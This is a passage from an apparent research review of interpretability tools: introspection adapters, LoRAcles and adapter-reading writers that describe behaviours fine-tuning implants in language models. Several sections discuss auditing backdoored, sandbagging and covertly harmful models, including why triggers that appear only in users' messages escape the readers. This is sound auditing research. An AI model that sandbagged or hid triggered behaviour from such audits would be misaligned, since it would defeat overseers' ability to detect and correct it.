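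A reader can also miss a trigger that appears only in users' messages. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted harmful answers. Their reader detected the willingness to comply at least once in seven of the nine, but never mentioned encryption. They point out that the ciphers' names appeared only in the users' messages, so the models had never learned to treat them as part of the assistant's behaviour.

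An equivalent prompt for a model with a trigger has to include the trigger. The prompt "bring up the NBA" alone would make the base model discuss basketball with everyone.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues kept the basic design of DIT but used larger models, more varied fine-tunes and a second training stage. They call the resulting reader an introspection adapter. Their 682 training models cover eight categories of behaviour: quirks, rare quirks, backdoors, simple decision rules, harmful roles, benign roles, harmful behaviour mixed with distracting quirks, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on some questions). For example, one model adds mistakes when asked to correct spelling, and another always recommends the cheapest house.

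For most categories, the researchers again produced the training answers with a system prompt, then had a judge model discard answers that didn't show the behaviour. They also tried to remove accidental clues by rewriting answers that stated a decision rule outright and adding examples in which the wrong trigger led to an ordinary answer. The reader's labels are first-person statements, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

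The first stage of the reader's training resembles DIT, except that it uses about 100 differently worded questions for each model. The second stage aims to reduce invented answers:

1. Apply the reader to the 10% of models held back from the first stage, and collect its answers.
2. Have a judge score each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it matches the true behaviour.
3. Pair each answer that scored at least 7 with answers that scored at least 2 points lower. Add pairs that match the true description against descriptions of unrelated behaviours.
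4. Train the reader to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For instance, if three answers score 9, 8 and 4, the 9 and the 8 each form a pair with the 4 but not with each other. DPO improved accuracy on both familiar categories and AuditBench.

Shenoy and colleagues measured the effect of model size by training readers for three Qwen3 models on five of the categories, without the DPO stage. Accuracy on behaviours held out from training rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Accuracy also rose with the number of training categories. For the 14-billion-parameter model, readers trained on a single category described 20.5% of held-out behaviours correctly, while a reader trained on seven described 64.4%. On AuditBench, the gains from adding categories levelled off after five.

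These percentages reflect a lenient standard. A judge answered yes or no to whether a description named the model's specific type of behaviour. Under its instructions, "I have issues with response length" is correct for a model that writes very long answers when short ones would do. A promise to mention animal welfare on every subject is correct for a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals. Such answers would give an auditor a good lead, but as prompts, the first wouldn't tell the base model whether to write more or less, and the second would produce a different behaviour.

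### Where the description comes from

A reader of this kind can be small. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the full reader's performance. A constant vector added in one layer more than doubled the rate of correct self-reports compared with no reader.

The constant vector is the same for every modified model, so it can't contain anything about a particular fine-tune. The details in a correct answer must therefore come from the modified model itself. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their adapters mostly bring out knowledge that the model already has. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their reader works from the modified weights or from the activations those weights produce.

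But the reader's training data also influence its reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an introspection adapter to the unmodified base model, many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's training data. Adding models with benign roles to the training data reduced correct reports of harmful AuditBench behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples trained the reader not to report harm.

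The reader's answers can also repeat the form of its training labels. In tests on two models that another team had trained to sandbag, the reader typically claimed that the model would fail on some category of questions unless the user supplied a password. All the sandbagging examples in its training data worked this way, but the two models did not. A prompt based on this answer would include a password rule that the modified model doesn't have.

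How often an introspection adapter reports a behaviour also depends on when the behaviour was added. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours that the models never disclosed when questioned directly. An adapter trained on the original model, before the behaviours were added, reported them in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the behaviour was already in the base model throughout the adapter's training, the rates were 8% and 10%. An introspection adapter can therefore report some features of its base model, though less reliably than it reports changes to that model.

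Checking a proposed description may be easier than producing one. In a separate experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training, including some about whether the model had a particular behaviour. The reader answered over 90% of those correctly. An auditor could use such a reader to choose among descriptions from another method.

### Taking weights as input

Both of these readers have to run the modified model. The reader in *Weight Oracles* (2026) instead takes the weight update as its input. Han and colleagues classified a LoRA adapter's attributes and predicted its performance from its weights, without running the model, but their method doesn't write descriptions.

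Projecting an adapter's weights onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does with activations, may not be specific enough to tell adapters apart. Swadha and colleagues tried this on three adapters trained for the household game ALFWorld. For each adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in at least one layer and direction, so a word's best rank didn't distinguish the adapters.

De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAcles*, trained language models to answer questions about adapter weights. They fine-tuned each adapter on a few ordinary documents, then trained the language model to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights. This doesn't require anyone to design a behaviour, so it is much easier to scale, and they used up to 100,000 adapters.

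In the published *LoRAcles* training data, each adapter was trained on 1 to 22 web documents, on subjects including asthma management, aquarium cleaning and weather reports from Saint Lucia. Some questions ask for the topic in a short phrase, some ask for a detailed account of facts, patterns and tone, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the training covered dog adoption. The learning rate and the number of passes through the documents vary so that the reader model is trained on adapters made in different ways.

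The model card *LoRAcle* explains how one version, for a coding model with 30 billion parameters, turns weights into something a language model can read:

1. Take seven types of weight matrix in each of the model's 48 layers.
2. For each type, find the 16 strongest directions of the update. These are input directions for matrices that read from the model's main activation vector, and output directions for matrices that write to it.
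3. Put the resulting 7 × 48 × 16 = 5,376 vectors into the reader at a row of placeholder tokens.
4. Ask a question, and train the reader to give the known answer.

The conversion loses the update's sign and overall scale. The directions come from ΔWᵀΔW or ΔWΔWᵀ, which are the same for ΔW and −ΔW, and the reader rescales every vector. An adapter, its exact opposite and a version ten times as strong would therefore give the reader practically the same input. Yet subtracting an update that makes a model sycophantic can have the opposite effect on behaviour from adding it. Adapters trained for opposite traits are not exact opposites, so the reader may still be able to distinguish them.

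In the model card's wrong-adapter control, which used 181 adapters held out from training, the reader's average loss on the correct answer was 1.80 nats per token with the right adapter, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 17%, 8% and 7%. The reader clearly uses the weights it receives, but its developers warn that it can attach facts to the wrong person or thing, for example by describing the right event under the wrong name.

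De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles achieved the best results so far on AuditBench and detected subtle changes such as those from subliminal learning. They also describe LoRAcles as the first tool with non-trivial success at stating semantic triggers, which depend on a message's meaning, such as whether it asks for spelling corrections. The trigger in the DIT experiment was an arbitrary code, not a semantic trigger, so this success doesn't overturn that negative result.

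The developers' smaller experiments suggest that triggers remain difficult. The project page *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* compares readers trained on different numbers of adapters. The table shows the share of all their answers that a judge accepted.

| Training adapters | Held-out behaviours | Triggers | Other unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 19.2% | 15.0% | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 15.8% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
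| 7,500 | 15.8% | 8.8% | 14.1% |
| 10,000 | 18.3% | 6.2% | 15.6% |
| 25,000 | 21.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |

Training on more adapters improved performance on unfamiliar models, but performance on the trigger test appeared to decline. That test covers only 20 models, so the decline may be noise. The largest run also used half as many training steps per adapter as the others, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the number of adapters.

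De Schamphelaere and colleagues list two main weaknesses of LoRAcles. They are prone to hallucination, and they currently report only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. The second weakness matters to someone looking for an equivalent prompt even when everything a LoRAcle reports is true. If a fine-tune makes a model write like a lawyer and also refuse refunds, the description "writes like a lawyer" is correct, but using it as a prompt would reproduce only half of the behaviour.

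### Averaging models to get more training data

Readers can also memorise the models they train on. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained introspection adapters on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' modified models. After about 300 steps, the reader had trained on each model around 18 times and its training loss was below 0.01. Its performance on AuditBench peaked at about the same point and then declined slightly.

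Their remedy is to create new training models by averaging the weights of existing ones:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

Averaging the weight changes from pairs of fine-tunes gave the researchers 16,778 additional training examples without further fine-tuning. For example, if one fine-tune changes two weights by (4, 0) and another changes them by (0, 8), an equal average changes them by (2, 4). When both fine-tunes start from the same base model, the averaged model usually shows some of both behaviours. For short labels, the reader trains on both labels, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. For longer ones, a language model combines the two descriptions into one sentence.

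On AuditBench, a reader trained mostly on averaged models kept improving for longer than the ordinary reader, and its best result was 4.7 percentage points higher. In a separate test on language tasks, adding random noise to the weights generally didn't help, so more varied inputs alone don't explain the benefit. However, averaging can only recombine behaviours already in the training set, and Boëlle and colleagues expect changes such as a switch to reinforcement learning to remain difficult.

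The test on language tasks used adapters trained for jobs such as translation or finding the largest number in a list. When both the training and test adapters had rank one, averaging raised the reader's grade from 3.95 to 4.24 out of 5. But the reader's training had included other adapters for the same 90 tasks, trained on different examples. The test therefore shows that a reader can recognise a familiar task in new weights, which is easier than describing an unfamiliar one.

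### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what each fine-tune would contain. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead studied the side effects of fine-tuning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on customer-support conversations may unknowingly weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

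The study used 213 adapters that other people had published for Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The base and modified models each answered 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and privacy violations, and a judge scored how far each answer complied, from 1 to 5. The label is the difference between the two models' average scores. If the base model averages 1.4 on fraud and the modified model averages 2.1, the modified model is riskier by 0.7 points. Because these labels come from measured behaviour, they don't depend on what the adapter's developer intended.

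Yoshida and colleagues also introduced the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), which gives the reader the base model's output and the fine-tune's contribution separately. In an ordinary introspection adapter, each layer passes on only their sum. If the two are (3, 1) and (1, 2), later layers receive (4, 3), from which the fine-tune's contribution is hard to recover.

In the hardest test, both the adapters and the request categories were new to the reader, which had to determine whether the modified model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table also includes a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations.

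| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the modified model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Untrained self-report did worse than guessing at random among the three answers. DAIA had a modest advantage on Qwen, but on Gemma it was hardly better than always giving the same answer. DAIA on Gemma did worse than the ordinary adapter on a measure that weights the three labels equally (26.3 against 36.7), so it probably favoured the most common label there. Side effects are much harder to report than the implanted behaviours that earlier readers had handled.

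Unlike a probe, a reader can also explain a change. When Yoshida and colleagues asked for reports of 200 to 300 words, both kinds of introspection adapter scored higher than the untrained models on coverage and precision, and DAIA scored highest. Such a report may help an auditor decide what to test, but a description like "somewhat more willing to help with fraud" would make a poor equivalent prompt, because it doesn't specify which requests the modified model accepts and the base model may refuse to follow it.

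### Labels that began as prompts

Many of the training labels for DIT and introspection adapters are short versions of the system prompts used to create the fine-tunes. A reader trained to recover these labels is therefore partly learning to undo context distillation, at least for the kinds of instruction in its training data.

This makes the test models an unusually easy case. They were trained on answers from a prompted model, and Shenoy and colleagues discarded most of the answers that didn't follow the prompt. So for most of these models, there is a prompt that produces roughly the right behaviour. Not every fine-tune has one. For example, base models mostly ignored the two ALFWorld habits when Swadha and colleagues stated them in text.

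Even here, the original instruction may describe a quirk well but produce it far too often when used to prompt the base model. In the rare-quirk category, only 6% to 15% of the training answers show the quirk. If the instruction is to begin every statement with a made-up time of day, the prompted base model might do so in nearly every answer, while the fine-tuned model might do so in about one in ten.

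LoRAcles have a different limitation. They are trained on labels that describe documents, so they learn to state what an adapter was trained on. A description such as "trained on asthma advice" may be true, but it isn't an instruction, and the base model may already know much of that advice.

None of these projects reports prompting the base model with the reader's descriptions and measuring how closely its behavior matches the modified model's. This test would be easy to run for models made from system prompts, and the original prompt would provide a standard of comparison, as it did when Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested SALVE.

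In a forum discussion of their paper, Goel and colleagues mention some evidence from the opposite direction. Soft prompts made two models behave very similarly, but when they tried to interpret those prompts, the results resembled neither the true difference between the models nor the trigger.

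## Rewriting an adapter as an instruction document

Swadha and colleagues recovered whole instruction documents from LoRA adapters. To test the documents as descriptions, they counted how many of the original instructions each one stated. They also tested whether the documents helped models with the same tasks when given as prompts.

The documents are agent skills, which *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as reusable folders whose main file contains written instructions for a type of task, such as reviewing code. On its 87 tasks, skills chosen by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. But a plausible skill document is not necessarily useful. When three of the agents wrote their own skills first, they did worse than with no skill, partly because some of those skills were confidently wrong.

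A model has to reprocess a skill's text at every step of a task. To avoid this, some developers convert skills into adapters, which need no text in the prompt.

### How the skill gets into the adapter

*LatentSkill* (2026) trains a hypernetwork that turns a skill document into an adapter in a single pass. The first stage of training uses about 171,000 documents, and the model with the adapter has to output the document the adapter was made from. In the second stage, it has to imitate recorded agent runs. Swadha and colleagues took adapters from both stages.

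They also made recitation adapters, which output their document after a trigger, and behavioural adapters. They trained the behavioural adapters by context distillation on requests written by the base model, about 240 per skill.

Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, used a similar recipe to make adapters for 21 software-engineering skills. The model solved 65 of 210 tasks with the adapters, 54 with the full documents in its prompt, and 59 with neither. Loading the wrong adapter reduced performance. The margins are small, but they show that an adapter can do better than the document it was made from, in which case even a perfect copy of the document would not be an equivalent prompt.

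### Reading the weights without running them

Swadha and colleagues compared their readers on 37 skills that the readers had not seen in training. The hypernetwork generated the adapters, which modified Qwen3-8B and contained about 21.8 million parameters each.

One reader converts the adapter into a soft prompt for a writing model. The resulting document contained about as many correct instructions with the wrong adapter as with the right one. But the writing model also received keywords and instruction lines that another method had extracted from the adapter. These appear to have stayed the same in the wrong-adapter control, so they probably account for most of the correct instructions. The control therefore shows that the soft prompt added almost nothing, but it doesn't show that the whole document was invented.

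To find the keywords, the researchers first subtracted the average weight update from each adapter's update, which removed what the adapters had in common. Updates for different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and only 11.6% of their energy (the sum of the squared entries) remained after the subtraction. The researchers then projected the main output directions of the remainder onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does with activations. Of the 40 highest-ranked words for an adapter, 73% appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents.

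A small trained encoder can also match adapters to documents, and it picked the right one from 237 candidates for all 37 skills. An auditor usually won't have the right document among the candidates, so the encoder also retrieved the 30 closest lines from a bank of about 209,000 instructions in the training documents. These lines matched 24.6% of the original instructions, compared with 0.2% for lines retrieved using a wrong adapter. A model trained to write a document from the keywords and lines stated only 22.3% of the original instructions, so it did no better than the lines alone.

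### The Executing Writer

The most successful reader, the Executing Writer, runs the adapter instead of treating its weights as data:

1. Attach the skill's adapter to the base model and freeze both.
2. Add a second adapter of rank 16, the writer.
3. Ask the combined model to write the skill document.
4. Train only the writer to make the original document more likely, and repeat this for more than 10,000 skills.
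5. Attach the trained writer to a model with an unfamiliar adapter and make the same request.

If s is a document, Δ(s) its adapter and φ the writer, training minimises

L(φ) = average of −ln P(s | request; M + Δ(s) + φ).

This is the same arrangement as in Diff Interpretation Tuning, except that the answer is a document of hundreds or thousands of words.

Swadha and colleagues trained two versions, one that receives only the request and one that also receives the keywords and retrieved lines. The table compares both with the other readers. Its last column gives the share of each document's content that the original doesn't support.

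| Reader | Instructions stated | With a wrong adapter | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest training document, copied | 26.9% | – | 66% |
| Writer with keywords | 16.1% | 3.3% | – |
| Writer with keywords and lines | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Writer with a soft prompt, 4 billion parameters | 22.7% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and text | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |

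Copying a similar document scored higher than most of the writers, but seven of the test skills had near-copies in the training data. Without those seven, copying scored 15.3%, while the Executing Writers still scored 37% and 40%.

The wrong-adapter control in the last row changed only the adapter, so the writer still had keywords and lines for the right skill. The score still fell to 1.3%, which means the writer followed the adapter when it conflicted with the keywords and lines.

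The recovered documents contain errors that a reader without the original could easily miss. One skill covered Zustand, a JavaScript library for managing an app's data. The recovered version included 68% of the instructions and kept most of the structure and code, but it renamed one function and dropped another. For a skill that routes animation requests, the recovered version included 27% of the instructions, added a level of organisation missing from the original and was almost twice as long.

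The percentages depend on the judge model. A second judge gave the Executing Writers about 60%, and the two judges agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts. Swadha and colleagues checked 12 disagreements by hand and found the second judge too lenient in about ten. For example, it accepted "cherry-pick supporting data" as a statement of "avoid cherry-picking". No human labels support the percentages, but both judges ranked the Executing Writers first, so the ranking is more reliable.

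*LatentSkill* presents its adapters as less exposed than plain text for storing skills, but it tests only extraction attacks made through the prompt. Someone with the adapter's weights can recover much more.

### The adapter gap

Counting instructions requires a judge. Swadha and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't, the adapter gap:

G = average of [ln q(s | Δ(s)) − ln q(s | Δ(s′))] / |s|.

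Here |s| is the document's length in tokens, Δ(s′) is the adapter for a different skill, and q is the probability that the reader assigns to the true document when it has that adapter. A reader that ignores the adapter has a gap of zero. Multiplying G by |s| / ln 2 converts it into bits for the whole document.

The Executing Writer with text had an average loss of 0.289 nats per token with the right adapter and 3.934 with a wrong one, corresponding to typical token probabilities of about 75% and 2%. The gap of 3.645 nats per token is about 5,260 bits over a 1,000-token document. The reader that uses a soft prompt had losses of 1.220 and 1.221, a gap of about one bit over the same length, which is less than the log₂ 11,000 ≈ 13.4 bits needed to name one of the 11,000 training skills.

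The Executing Writer's figure is partly due to the wrong adapter making the model write a different document. With no skill adapter attached, the loss was about 1.74, which reduces the gap to 1.45 nats per token, or about 2,100 bits. The keywords and retrieved lines provided about 180 bits, measured against a wrong adapter.

The soft prompt could have carried more information, since the same reader learned to use the adapter fully when trained on only eight skills. With thousands of skills, the gap stayed tiny even on the training documents, so overfitting doesn't explain the failure. Swadha and colleagues argue that such a reader has to learn, from a few thousand examples, what the base model would do with the weights. When the adapter is run, the base model uses the weights directly. LoRAcles also take weights as input and can answer questions about them, so the one-bit result applies to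 the encoders in this study, not to weight-reading in general.

### Where the Executing Writer fails

The Executing Writer easily recovers instructions from recitation adapters, especially at higher rank. Without retraining, its two versions recovered 72% and 80% of the instructions from rank-16 adapters for the 37 skills, and 92% from rank-64 adapters. Even the rank-16 adapters could reproduce their documents exactly, so the higher rank made the text easier to retrieve rather than increasing how much was stored.

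To test the documents as prompts, the researchers wrote 323 tasks for 41 skills from *SkillsBench*. Each task required three to six specific behaviours from a skill. The base model scored 55.5% with no document and 77.0% with the original. The table shows the results for rank-64 adapters. Neither version of the writer received keywords or lines in these tests.

| Source of the recovered document | Instructions stated | Task score | Share of the original's gain |
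|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation adapter, writer trained with text | 93.3% | 75.1% | 91% |
| Recitation adapter, writer trained on adapters only | 90.2% | 73.8% | 85% |
| Behavioural adapter, writer trained with text | 1.1% | 55.7% | 1% |
| Behavioural adapter, writer trained on adapters only | 1.9% | 54.6% | −4% |

With the behavioural adapters attached and no document, the model recovered 47% of the gain at rank 64 and 58% at rank 16, so the adapters contained a good part of the skill. None of it reached the recovered documents, in which the writers stated a smaller share of the instructions than the 8.3% they stated when given a wrong adapter. That control score reflects standard passages shared by many skills.

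Recovering a document from a recitation adapter is a form of extraction, because anyone who knew the trigger could make the adapted model print the document. The hypernetwork's second stage doesn't train on the documents, but the writer still recovered 38.7% from second-stage adapters, probably because text stored during the first stage survived.

In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, Swadha and colleagues trained a writer on 45 behavioural adapters, and it did only slightly better. It stated about 7% of the instructions for eight new skills, compared with 1% when given the wrong adapter, and the difference was not statistically significant. For a skill about architecture diagrams, it wrote "AI Assistant for Code Review and Documentation".

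This writer had memorised its training documents, so training it on more adapters might help. The readers that Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues trained on hundreds or thousands of models could often name a topic or type of behaviour. But a skill document contains many separate instructions, and nobody has shown that training on more adapters would let a writer recover those as well.

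One method that needs no training recovered some of the effect without the instructions. It samples text after exaggerating the difference between the two models, using the scores

ln p_adapted + (ln p_adapted − ln p_base).

If the adapter raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the token's weight before rescaling is 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.2) = 0.8. In a test of only ten skills, using the resulting text as a prompt improved predictions of the prompted model's answers 19% as much as using the original document did, while text from a wrong adapter made the predictions worse. The resulting text stated less than 5% of the original document's instructions.

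### Recovered documents in an agent's prompt

The researchers also ran four of the benchmark's tasks, eight times each, with Claude Haiku 5.5, because their own tasks might favour their documents. Haiku passed 59.7% of the automatic checks with no skill, 85.0% with the original skills, and about 83% with either set of skills recovered from recitation adapters.

On a task about detecting network intrusions, Haiku succeeded in five of eight runs with the original skill and in five with one recovered version, but in none with the other. This failure isn't visible in the averages. With only four tasks, the experiment can't rule out a loss of about 12 percentage points from using recovered documents.

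### An agent that compares the two models

For behavioural adapters, Swadha and colleagues gave up on trained writers and used an agent instead. The agent is a Claude model in a sandbox with access to both the base model and the adapted one. It can have both models play the same game and find the first step where they differ, or describe a situation and ask each model for its next action. From these observations it writes a document of up to about 800 words. It tests drafts by putting them in the base model's prompt and measuring how often the base model picks the same action as the adapted model in about 500 situations.

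The main test was ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a household game with six types of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. Its 134 test games take place in unfamiliar rooms. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 25.4% of them without an adapter and 81.3% with one trained on 1,477 expert games.

In one version of the experiment, Claude Haiku wrote a document in a single session and never saw how often its drafts won games. In another, the stronger Claude Sonnet revised its drafts for up to five rounds, using their success on practice games as a reward, much as prompt optimisers do. The range runs from the worst session to the best, and the last column shows the share of the adapter's gain.

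| What the writing agent had | Games won | Range | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, right adapter | 58.1% | 42–72% | 58% |
| One session, wrong adapter | 52.1% | 30–64% | 48% |
| One session, right adapter but no task description | 49.6% | 2–66% | 43% |
| One session, ten expert games and no adapter | 58.8% | 46–74% | 60% |
| Reward loop, right adapter | 65.3% | 54–69% | 71% |
| Reward loop, wrong adapter | 66.0% | 60–72% | 72% |
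| Reward loop, no adapter | 67.3% | 59–81% | 75% |

The documents work, but little of their benefit seems to come from the adapter. In the reward loop, documents written with the adapter led to 2 percentage points fewer wins than those written without it (95% interval from −7.6 to 3.8). The adapter imitates competent play, and a capable writer can work out most of how to play that way from the task and the practice games. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) also reports strong results on ALFWorld without an adapter. Qwen3.5-9B won 98.5% of its test games using a skill library extracted from GPT-4o's games.

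The comparison is also limited because two sessions with identical set-ups could differ by more than 20 points, and each set-up had only 2 to 12 sessions.

Although the prompted model recovered 58% of the gain, it often chose different actions from the adapted model. With the one-session documents, the base model chose the adapted model's action 64.6% of the time, compared with 58.1% without a document, closing only about 16% of the gap to full agreement.

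The adapted model and the prompted base model also win different games. The adapted model won every game that involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object, but none of the 17 that required two objects. With documents from the reward loop, the base model won 35% of the two-object games but only 54% to 75% of the games in each of the other three categories. The adapter had not learned to go back for the second object, a rule that is easy to write down.

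### Conventions that nobody could guess

The adapter matters more when its behaviour is arbitrary. Swadha and colleagues tested this with an adapter they had made for a separate project and released in a public collection, *Adaptive Minds*. The adapter converts a command for Docker, a tool that runs software in isolated containers, into a configuration file. The expected files follow conventions that can't be inferred from the command, such as a fixed project name.

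The table compares this task with three artificial ones, using documents from one-session agents. The control is an agent with an adapter for a different task.

| Task | Right adapter | Wrong adapter | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker configuration | 0.212 | 0.000 | 0.127 to 0.315 |
| Sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule | 0.873 | 0.645 | 0.148 to 0.323 |
| Calculating fees | 0.467 | 0.394 | −0.034 to 0.176 |
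| Writing in a house format | 0.908 | 0.893 | −0.028 to 0.063 |

For the Docker task, the score is the share of files that are exactly right. Every session with a wrong adapter scored zero, so the correct conventions must have come from the right adapter. On the fee and format tasks, the agent could infer much of the behaviour from the inputs and the task description, and the adapter made no clear difference.

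Even on the Docker task, the documents reproduced only part of what the adapter does. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet wrote documents after two to four queries to the adapted model. Prompting with them produced exact files 26.3% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the adapter, or about 44% of the adapter's gain. On a score that gives credit for each correct field, they recovered about 84% of the gain. The documents nearly matched the adapter on logging options (38% against 40%), but not on health checks (8% against 70%). Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt worked better than any of the documents, producing exact files 43.5% of the time.

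### Rules the agent finds and the model ignores

The two pointless ALFWorld habits, checking the inventory just before the winning move and typing "look" after first picking something up, test the same idea within a single game. The agents' documents contained the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never contained the other adapter's rule. Two agents read ten expert games containing the inventory habit, and both missed it. When the researchers gave agents a list of the points where the two models first differed, all six found it.

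The documents almost completely failed as prompts. With them, the base model won while following the inventory rule in 0.5% of games and the "look" rule in 5.3%. These rates differed from those with documents written for the other adapter by an average of 2.9 percentage points, below the target of 15 that the researchers had set in advance.

Stating the rule more clearly hardly helped with the inventory habit. Given a text that stated the rule outright, the base model typed "inventory" at some point in 84% of games, but it did so just before its last step only 7.5% of the time. To follow the rule, the model has to identify the winning move before making it. The adapted model learned this timing from examples.

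Swadha and colleagues then trained adapters on the two habits that the base model could follow from text more than half the time. One is checking the inventory right after picking up the first object, and the other is examining that object right after picking it up. Each habit had three reward-loop sessions. With the resulting documents, the model won while following the habit in 9%, 25% and 41% of games for checking the inventory, and in 0%, 0% and 22% for examining the object. The adapted models did so in 78% of practice games. Documents written for one habit never led the model to follow the other, so the successes came from the adapter.

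The hidden habits also left a trace in the activations. The researchers averaged the difference between the adapted and base models' activations over 200 game situations, subtracted the average for three ALFWorld adapters, and applied the logit lens. "Inventory" ranked first for the adapter with that habit and 447th and 5,113th for the others. Projecting the weights, by contrast, did not distinguish the adapters. But the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results. An auditor would also need related adapters to subtract, and could not tell from the word "inventory" alone when to type it.

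### Moving a recovered document to another model

Swadha and colleagues gave the ALFWorld documents unchanged to two other models to test whether documents can transfer between models, which adapters normally can't. The table shows the share of games won.

| Text in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| One-session document, right adapter | 61.2% | 54.5% | 66.4% |
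| Reward-loop documents, right adapter | 67.6% | 45.4% | 38.5% |
| Reward-loop documents, no adapter | 65.8% | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| Three example games | 70.9% | 26.9% | 39.6% |

The one-session document helped the new models more than it helped the original model, adding 49 and 64 percentage points compared with 36. This is partly because, without help, the new models fail mostly by typing invalid commands, which almost any document about the game would correct. Testing a control document that explained only the command format would show how much of the gain comes from correcting these commands.

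Swadha and colleagues suggest that the reward loop may fit documents too closely to the original model, which would explain why the one-session document transfers better. However, the comparison favours the one-session document, because they chose it for its success on practice games but averaged the reward-loop documents over five sessions. Documents written without the adapter transferred about as well as those written with it, so successful transfer is evidence that a document is useful, but not that it describes the adapter.

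Other research suggests that gains this large are unusual. *SkillGen* (2026) moved written skills between models in 120 combinations. In 70% of them the skill did no harm, and in 42% it raised the score by more than 5 percentage points. In *SKILL.PNG* (2026), a text skill optimised for Qwen3.5-4B raised three other models' scores by about 2 to 6 points on one benchmark but did not help significantly on the other benchmarks. *WikiSkill* (2026) finds that skills transfer well when they contain general procedures but can do harm when they contain workarounds for one model's weaknesses.

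The receiving model also has to be able to carry out the instructions. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave weaker models skills that worked for stronger ones, and in six of eight cases the weaker models did worse than with no skill. The researchers attribute this to missing steps, such as checking a result, that strong models add unprompted. Rewriting the skills to include these steps raised scores in all eight cases.

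Swadha and colleagues saw the reverse on the fee calculations. Qwen3.5-4B scored only 53% with the best document an agent wrote for that task, compared with 70% with the adapter. Claude Haiku scored 96% with the same kind of document, so the text was good enough, but the small model could not do the arithmetic reliably. A low score on the base model therefore doesn't prove that a recovered document is wrong.

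Text is no longer the only way to move a skill between models. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) converts an adapter made for one model family into an adapter for another, without training data or further fine-tuning. The converted adapter is still a set of numbers that people cannot read, and only someone who can attach an adapter to the new model can use it.

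## What written instructions cannot carry

When a model is given a correct rule and doesn't follow it, as in the household game, a better wording might help, or it might be that no wording works. The model's behavior looks the same in both cases. A few results prove that no prompt of a certain kind can have a certain effect, but most show only that a particular search or text failed.

### How a prompt acts on attention

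An attention head takes a weighted average over tokens. It computes the weights from a score for each pair of tokens and scales them to add up to one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that a prefix, meaning anything placed before the content, can't change the relative weights of the content tokens. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three content tokens. If a prefix token then attracts a quarter of the attention, those weights fall to 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075, which are in the same ratio.

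The effect on the head's output is just as restricted. Let t be the output without the prefix, u the vector that the prefix token contributes, and a the share of attention it attracts. The new output is

a·u + (1 − a)·t.

With t = (2, 0), u = (0, 4) and a = 0.25, this gives (1.5, 1). The vector u doesn't depend on the content, so the content affects only the size of the push. A longer prefix offers more directions to push in. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves, and therefore which content tokens matter most.

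Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten numbers in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix instead gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and a prefix can't reverse that order.

They also tried a 40-layer model that could already sort in both directions and add one or two to every number. With a trained prefix, it reached 93% accuracy on a new combination, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, but only 1% on replacing each number with the number of times it occurs. In a similar four-layer model, a rank-one LoRA adapter learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. The adapter changed only the MLPs, which changed the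 inputs to later attention layers, so the task didn't require new attention matrices.

The exact result covers only the first attention layer. By the second layer, the prefix has already changed the vectors for the content tokens, so the proportions can shift. For two attention layers with no MLP between them, Petrov and colleagues show that the terms a prefix adds to the attention score for each pair of tokens depend on one token at a time, while fine-tuning can also change how the two tokens interact. They leave open how far these limits apply to large pretrained models.

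### Transformers built to obey a prompt

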